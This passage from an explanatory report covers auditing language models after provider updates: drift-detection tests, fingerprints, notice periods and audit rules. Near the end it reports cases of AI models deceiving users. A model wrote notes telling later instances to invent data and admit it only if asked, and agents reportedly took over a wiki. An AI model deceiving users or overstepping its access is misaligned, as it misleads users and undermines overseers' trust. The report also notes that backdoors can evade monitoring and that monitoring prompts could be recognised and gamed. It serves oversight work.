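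If a large test shows that the app fails less often than the interface, the company can fairly object when someone applies the interface result to its app, but the app's lower rate doesn't justify dismissing the failure for its business customers.

Two routes to the same interface can have different requirements. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring anyone who called its GPT-4.1 models through the intermediary OpenRouter to request at least 16 tokens of output, but did not require this of those who called OpenAI directly. An automatic check that asked for a single token therefore stopped working through OpenRouter but still worked when it called OpenAI directly.

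### Watching the failure rate continuously

If nobody announces an update, the auditor has to detect it. Repeating the full test every week brings back the problem of checking until something looks significant. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that an auditor can check as often as desired.

Outsiders can start with a scoring function that gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. The scores of a model's answers to many prompts form its behaviour distribution. Comparing distributions reveals more than comparing averages. If all of one model's answers score 0.5, and half of another's score 0 and half score 1, the two models have the same average, but only the second produces extremely toxic text.

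The test works like a series of bets that the behaviour has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the old and new models both answer, and

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(score of the old model's answer) − φ(score of the new model's answer)).

φ is a small neural network whose output stays between −½ and ½. It learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old model, and each bet is fixed before the next scores are known. If the two behaviour distributions are the same, gains and losses balance on average, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check.

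In the pharmacy example, φ could simply be 0.25 for a failed request and −0.25 for a passed one. The wealth grows by half when only the old version fails and shrinks by half when only the new version does. After the thousand requests it would be

1.5³⁵ × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 44,

which is enough for an alarm. With 200 requests and 7 changes against 3, it would be only about 2. In practice the network needs some of the data to learn how to bet, so the test may take longer.

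Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on unsafe answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They repeated those comparisons only 24 times per model, so the assurance that false alarms are rare comes mainly from the mathematics behind the test.

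The auditor may not want an alarm for every trivial change, so the test has a tolerance ε, the largest distance between the two behaviour distributions that the auditor will ignore. Each bet's payoff is divided by e^ε, so small differences no longer make the bettor richer. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Over a thousand requests, this divides the wealth by about 45. The pharmacy's evidence would shrink from 44 to about 1, and the test would not raise an alarm.

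At this tolerance, the test still flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers trained on ordinary tasks such as translation, mathematics and describing code. One of them was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. This supports monitoring behaviours that an update was not meant to affect.

The method needs a scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviours such as deception. It can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The auditor also needs the old model's answers to the same prompts, so once the provider retires that model, the test can continue only until the saved answers run out.

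### Watching the text for any change

Other methods test for any change in a model's answers and don't need a grader. Dima and colleagues measured simple features of the text, such as word count, sentiment and the share of long words, and compared samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word count, this test calculates the share of texts in each sample that are at or below each length, then takes the largest gap between the two samples' shares.

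Researchers collected 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models, then mixed texts from two of the models to imitate an update that arrives while an auditor is collecting data. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count detected a three-point difference in the mix in 97% of comparisons. With 22,000, it detected a two-point difference in 84%. It never detected a one-point difference.

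Word count did well partly because these two models differed so much in length. The newer one wrote about 284 tokens per text and the older one about 107. If a new version wrote at the old length, it could give a different dose in every answer and a word-count test would not detect it. The samples are also far larger than the pharmacy's thousand requests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers. They give each model the same prompts several times and count how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The distance between the models is

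average matches between two old answers + average matches between two new answers − 2 × average matches between an old and a new answer.

If two old answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match in 12, and an old and a new answer match in only 9, the distance between the old and new sets is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the old and new labels many times and recalculate the distance each time to see how large it can get by chance.

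The test detected the typical alteration 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alterations included storing weights at lower precision and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It often detected training on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

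In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that eleven gave detectably different answers. The search company Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, and that the company knew nothing of the study before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so checking a host before using it as a substitute for a retired model is affordable.

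*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs such comparisons every few hours. It sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with an earlier set. Evidence accumulates from one check to the next, again like a bettor's wealth. In trials, the system detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and lower precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

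They also monitored several companies that host the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. When a service varies this much, an auditor can hardly tell an update from the service's normal behaviour, so it would be a poor place to run either half of a re-test.

### Watching a single token

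The cheapest methods need only the first token of an answer. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes sending the single letter "x" again and again and averaging the log probability of each possible next token before and after a given time. The test statistic is

S = average, over all these tokens, of the size of the change in mean log probability.

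This method works because most training changes nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly alters its response even to a meaningless prompt. In experiments with altered open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The live monitoring, which found 37 likely changes, was much less sensitive than those experiments. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of roughly 2.7 on average. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, but OpenAI could have made many changes too small to meet this threshold. The method also requires providers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the services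 the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by looking for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature T, the probability of the first of two such tokens is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ T)),

where the gap is the difference between their raw scores. If the scores are tied, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update creates a gap of 0.01. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises only to 50.2%, which would take a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the other token all but disappears.

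To find prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely output, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. The small rounding differences that make language models unpredictable let both tied tokens appear. The researchers found at least one such prompt on about three quarters of 131 commercial services.

Each later check repeats five of these prompts three times. Even an unchanged model that is perfectly tied between two answers will give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, so relying on one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 services. This is about 2.4 per service per year, compared with 0.86 in the log probability study,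 but the services and thresholds differed. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

| Method | What it compares | Requests per check | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Scores for one behaviour | Hundreds of graded answers | Behaviour without a reliable score, secret triggers |
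| Dima and colleagues | Length, sentiment and similar features | 3,000 to 22,000 texts | Wrong answers in the usual style |
| Gao and colleagues | Whole answers, token by token | 200 to 250 answers | Small changes in numerical precision |
| Leshin and colleagues | Meaning of short answers | 800 short answers | Small changes in settings, at first |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Probabilities of the first token | 24 hourly requests in each window | Services that hide the probabilities |
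| Chauvin and colleagues | First tokens that are nearly tied | 15 short requests | Services that hide the model's reasoning |

All these methods either send the same prompts repeatedly or need old answers to them, so a provider could try to recognise the monitoring and use the old model to answer only those prompts. This would be risky, because an auditor who occasionally used new prompts might notice the inconsistency.

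### What to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't show whether the system got better or worse. *RADE* defines drift as the share of requests on which two versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or declining to answer. If we treat passing and failing as the outcomes, the pharmacy's update has a drift of 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The drift would also be 5% if the update had repaired 15 failures and introduced 35.

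The distance between two output distributions also doesn't show whether a model has improved or worsened. Richter and colleagues' test flagged a change when they replaced Llama 3 with a model that translated much better, just as it did for models that had become more toxic. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two services and the difference in their programming accuracy. Two services could be far apart because they gave different kinds of wrong answers.

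Even a change with an obvious purpose can shift a model's outputs in an unexpected direction. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then added the line "Ignore the following: You are the brightest and happiest LLM ever." to its system prompt. The average sentiment of the reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their test detected the change easily, but someone who knew only the added line would probably have expected sentiment to rise.

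The failure rate can change without triggering an alarm. If the pharmacy's assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of answers, a sample of 250 contains about two or three such answers. An update could remove them all, or double their number, and barely affect a comparison of whole answers. Continuous monitoring is most useful for deciding when to run the full re-test, but the auditor should also run the re-test from time to time when there has been no alarm.

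Asking the provider what changed sometimes works. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Researchers also questioned providers for the log probability study, but xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. An auditor who gets no answer still knows roughly when the system changed, and can rerun the saved requests to check whether the failure rate changed with it.

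## What audits and regulations require when a model changes

New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini used the audit of investment decisions to test whether a language model's audit results stay accurate that long.

### One audit, run three times

The models judged a startup that was developing a language-learning tool, and the founder's name suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either famous (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prominent one in the same country. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model.

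The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, only one of them, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under its old identifier and through the same service. On average, it gave graduates of the famous universities 16,950 euros more than others in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026, a drop from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In 2025 the model also gave founders with French names more than those with White American names, but by 2026 that difference had disappeared.

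The evidence for a change is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single effect. The 5,400 answers use only 36 names, and answers that share a name are related. When Facchini treated the names as the units of analysis, a joint test of nine effects still found a difference that chance would produce about one time in 200. But no single effect, including the university premium, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the premium was 0.38, so this model seems to vary little between runs, though one repeat is too few to measure that well.

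The table gives the premium in euros for all four models and the successors their developers offered in September 2026. A decision not to invest counts as zero.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Successor's premium in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | Still available, shutdown set for January 2027 | 16,950 | 24,987 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
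| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Removed from Together AI's shared service on 14 May 2026 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

Whether Mistral's update reduced the premium depends on the unit. The successor's premium was about a fifth smaller in euros, but it more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied much less. An audit report that gave only one of these figures could make the update look like an improvement or a setback, depending on the figure.

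In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on six pitches. The premium appeared clearly in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models had changed since September. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose by about 34,000 euros in five weeks, from about 37,000, although the responses still named the same model.

### A bias that outlasts its audit

Facchini uses the term "temporal validity" for the period in which an audit result still accurately describes what a model identifier returns. In Facchini's theory, temporal validity depends on who decides when the model changes and on whether the audited property belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when to change it, but a company that buys access from a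 provider does not, so a bias common to the whole class can persist after the evidence for it has expired.

An investment fund that commissioned the 2025 audit would still be right a year later that its tool favoured graduates of famous universities, but it would be wrong about how much. If it used DeepSeek, it would also be wrong about where the preference appeared, because the successor model favoured these founders mainly in deciding whom to fund.

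How much of an audit remains valid after a model changes depends on the claims in it. The claim that these models favour famous universities held in all sixteen runs with the original pitch. A claim that OpenAI's model had a premium below 20,000 euros would have been true of gpt-4.1 but false of its successor. Regulators who set a limit need claims about the size of the premium, which are less likely to hold after an update.

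One remedy Facchini proposes is to audit all of a provider's successive models as a class. This works for a property that persists, but 22 of the 50 effects Queen and Zou studied had practically vanished from newer models. If a failure becomes rarer and nobody knows why, the auditor can't tell whether it was specific to the old model or is common to the class and only temporarily less visible. Facchini's theory therefore requires some of the missing causal knowledge.

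The study has one author and one task, and it compares the same identifier across a year for only one model. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those data can't be used to test it independently. The 2025 responses contain no record of which model produced them. Facchini also discloses using Claude to draft much of the text and help code the provider documents, then checking the work.

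### Notice periods and retirement

Those documents are the policies, contracts and changelogs of the five model developers and Together AI. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model. Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI promises two to three weeks, or three days if it redirects requests to another model. Google states no minimum for stable models.

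In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The promises appear in documentation that the providers can edit. None of the standard contracts guarantees a stable model, although large customers may negotiate other terms.

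Facchini points out that no notice period is as long as the year for which New York City accepts an audit. That is a demanding standard, because notice is useful mainly for giving an auditor time to run the old and new versions side by side, and three months is ample for that. Three days is hardly enough, especially if the auditor first has to learn of the announcement. Changes to the filters or serving software around a model are a bigger problem, because providers seldom give a date for them.

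### What the law treats as a change

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly bias audits, goes by the calendar. The auditor calculates, for each group of applicants,

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor normally uses records of the tool's past decisions, so one audit can mix two models. Suppose a tool selected half of the men and half of the women for six months. The vendor then changed the model, and for the next six months the tool selected half of the men but 30% of the women. With equal numbers of applicants in each period, women's impact ratio for the whole year is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80, while the ratio for the model now in use is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60. The law doesn't specify whether a tool with a new model is still the tool that the auditor examined.

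The European Union's AI Act instead ties reassessment to changes in the system. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

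A provider may have to test a changed system to learn whether the change affects compliance, and therefore whether the test was required. The Act separately requires monitoring of systems in use, which can supply some of the missing evidence. But Facchini notes that this duty falls on the company selling the hiring tool, while another company may control the model inside it. Facchini found no notice period in the Act for changes to that model.

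Ferrario and Hatherley add that many retrainings and recalibrations fall below the Act's threshold but still change how people should use the model. A doctor who has learned when to distrust a diagnostic system may need to know that it now makes different errors, even if it remains compliant. They propose thresholds for which changes providers should report to each group of users. They don't want every change announced, because a doctor in the middle of acute care has no time to read such notices.

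The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the developers of the underlying models. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They agree to update the report when they have reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training or new tools have materially changed the model's capabilities. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing has changed.

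California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report, so each sets its own threshold. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 omits the yearly third-party audits in an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

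Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the harms the law covers, such as a single incident that seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. The pharmacy assistant's forgotten questions are far below that level. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach closely. Illinois's SB 315 schedules yearly audits from 2028.

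The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an early form of the plan, which combined a list of expected changes with a protocol for making them safely. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release. This resembles the theory of permitted updates, but the manufacturer still tests each change when making it.

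| Rule | What calls for new evidence | What it requires about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A year since the last audit | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | A link between system and harm, after serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Doubt about the earlier safety case, or six months | Root-cause analysis of serious incidents, if available |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | No cause for changed test results |
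| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan | A description of each planned change, but no cause for a lower failure rate |

None of these five rules requires anyone to explain why a failure became rarer. The EU's rules come closest, but they require providers to look into causes only after something has gone badly wrong. An unexplained improvement may not count as a substantial modification, because it gives the provider little reason to doubt compliance. But the same update may have introduced new failures, which only a test would reveal.

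### How developers decide what to test again

Developers' own safety frameworks have mostly tied new evaluations to greater capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to updates that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Neither threshold would have covered the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because a model can become more sycophantic without becoming more capable.

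OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) shows what one developer retested when it changed its models. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its programming tool. Both releases have the same names, so the document distinguishes them by month. A customer who knows only that an audit covered "GPT-5.6 Sol" can't tell whether it covered the July or August version.

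OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. It used the latest versions of its older models and warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable because graders, policies and test sets change. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which it says covers the vast majority of use. Some paying customers can now choose a higher setting, and the results may not apply when they do.

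In simulated conversations about self-harm, 14.8% of replies from the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's rules. The rate fell to 3.3% with the June version, then rose to 9.9% with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such rise when it tried the new model on real users, and it plans to investigate the discrepancy. Factual errors fell by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI reports no experiments that explain any of these changes.

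OpenAI also left out some tests, and some of its reasons were stronger than others. It skipped one of three biology tests because the other two results were already below their danger thresholds. Under its majority rule, the third result could not have changed the verdict. It did not test the models' ability to improve AI systems, because the August version of Sol had performed similarly to the July version on several measures of general intelligence. That argument relies on the old evidence and on an assumption about how closely general intelligence is related to the ability to improve AI systems. The cybersecurity results come from near-final versions of the models. OpenAI says it added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities after that point, but training for other purposes can also change those capabilities.

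On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a policy for publishing failures before the company understands them. The policy followed a dispute about a dormant German wiki. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI knew its agents had taken over the site but did not disclose this because it didn't consider it a security incident. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case fits neither category neatly.

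Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations have no deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says each report will describe what happened, how OpenAI discovered it, any harm and what the company will do next.

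One of OpenAI's first six reports covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training sometimes wrote notes telling its later instances to deceive users. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a case in which the model could not find some historical data, so it told itself to invent the data and admit this only if asked. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI's promise to publish such reports quickly, even when it hasn't "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour.

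This order is sensible because a search for the cause can take months and other developers may have the same problem. But OpenAI warns that the reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs. An auditor can use them to decide what to test in the next version, but can't show that a failure has become rarer unless OpenAI also publishes the number of comparable cases it examined in each version.

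### Testing after changes or by the calendar

Facchini wants changes to trigger new audits and wants providers to announce them. The main argument is that a yearly audit may describe the current system for only part of the year. The two studies that monitored commercial services found about 0.86 and 2.4 changes per service per year. If changes arrive at random at a rate of r per year, then

average share of the year before the first change = (1 − e^(−r)) ÷ r.

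This gives about eight months at the lower rate and four and a half at the higher one. Many of the changes may not affect the failure the auditor cares about, and services differ, so these figures are a better guide to how long the audited system stays the same than to how long the finding remains correct.

A rule that requires a new audit only after a material change has a serious weakness, because the provider usually knows about the change and the auditor doesn't. A provider could avoid an audit by describing a replacement as maintenance, and even an honest provider could overlook a change in its serving software that affects answers. Audits on a fixed schedule don't depend on anyone noticing or admitting a change. The two triggers therefore work best together, with a new audit due after a material change or after a fixed period, whichever comes first.

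Providers can object that this would be expensive. DeepSeek's nine updates in nineteen months would mean a new audit about every two months. Requiring an audit before each release could also delay repairs, such as OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o, and more tests would mean more false alarms.

The delay is the easiest part to avoid, because a provider could release an urgent repair immediately and have it tested within days. The auditor can reduce the cost by running a small test after every change and the full audit only when the small test raises concerns or the provider replaces the model.

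Suppose the pharmacy's assistant now fails 4% of the time. After each update, the auditor sends it 200 requests and orders a full audit if it fails 14 or more. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the test still triggers a full audit about 3% of the time. The test catches a rise to 10% about 94% of the time, but it catches a rise to 6% less than a third of the time. Small tests are therefore good protection against a bad update, but they can't replace the full audit and are much too small to detect rare dangers such as a harmful dose.

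Changelogs help the auditor decide which tests to run. If an entry lists the Polish-language filter as the only change, the auditor would have reason to start with Polish requests. But a changelog lists only what the provider changed, and the change may affect other requests too. Changelogs are also easy to miss, so Facchini argues that every response should include the identifier requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint, which is a short code that changes with the system's configuration.

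Such a record would have revealed that Google redirected requests from one Gemini model to another. The model's name alone would not have revealed the change in Claude Fable 5.1, because the name stayed the same. A fingerprint would help only if it covered the filters, settings and serving software as well as the weights, and if outsiders could check that the provider computed it honestly.

Auditors could still compare versions after a model is retired if they had access to old snapshots. Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists, which makes such comparisons technically possible but gives outsiders no right to run the models. Providers may object that keeping old models online takes up scarce chips and leaves known security flaws open to attack. They could give auditors much of what they need by keeping each retired snapshot available to approved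 auditors for a few months, or by running the auditors' requests on it themselves.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report is easier to use after an update if it lists the version, the change, the cause and the expiry separately. The pharmacy's report could contain the following.

| Item | What the auditor writes down |
|---|---|
| Version | Identifier requested, model named in the responses, access route, test dates, prompts and settings, and any parts of the system the auditor couldn't see |
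| Change | What the supplier announced, what monitoring detected, which tests covered both versions, and which results come from the old version alone |
| Cause | Unknown, suspected or tested, with the experiment that supports it |
| Expiry | A final date, the events that end validity sooner, and who must report them |

The entry for the cause matters most when a failure rate has fallen. If the supplier retrained the model and replaced the filter in the same week, and the rate then fell from 6% to 4%, an accurate entry would list both changes, state that nobody has tested them separately, and give the cause as unknown. Mentioning only the retraining could lead readers to assume that it fixed the problem. The auditor can report the supplier's theory, if there is one, as "suspected", but should use "tested" only when someone has removed or restored the supposed cause and measured the result.

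The expiry entry needs both a date and a list of events. For the pharmacy, the date might be twelve months away, and the events might be a new model, a changed system prompt or filter, or an alarm from monitoring. The supplier contract should specify who reports these events to the auditor and how quickly.

Bad results expire just as good ones do. After an update, neither the pharmacy nor a critic can cite the old 4% as the current rate. But the expired report is still the best guide to what to test first.
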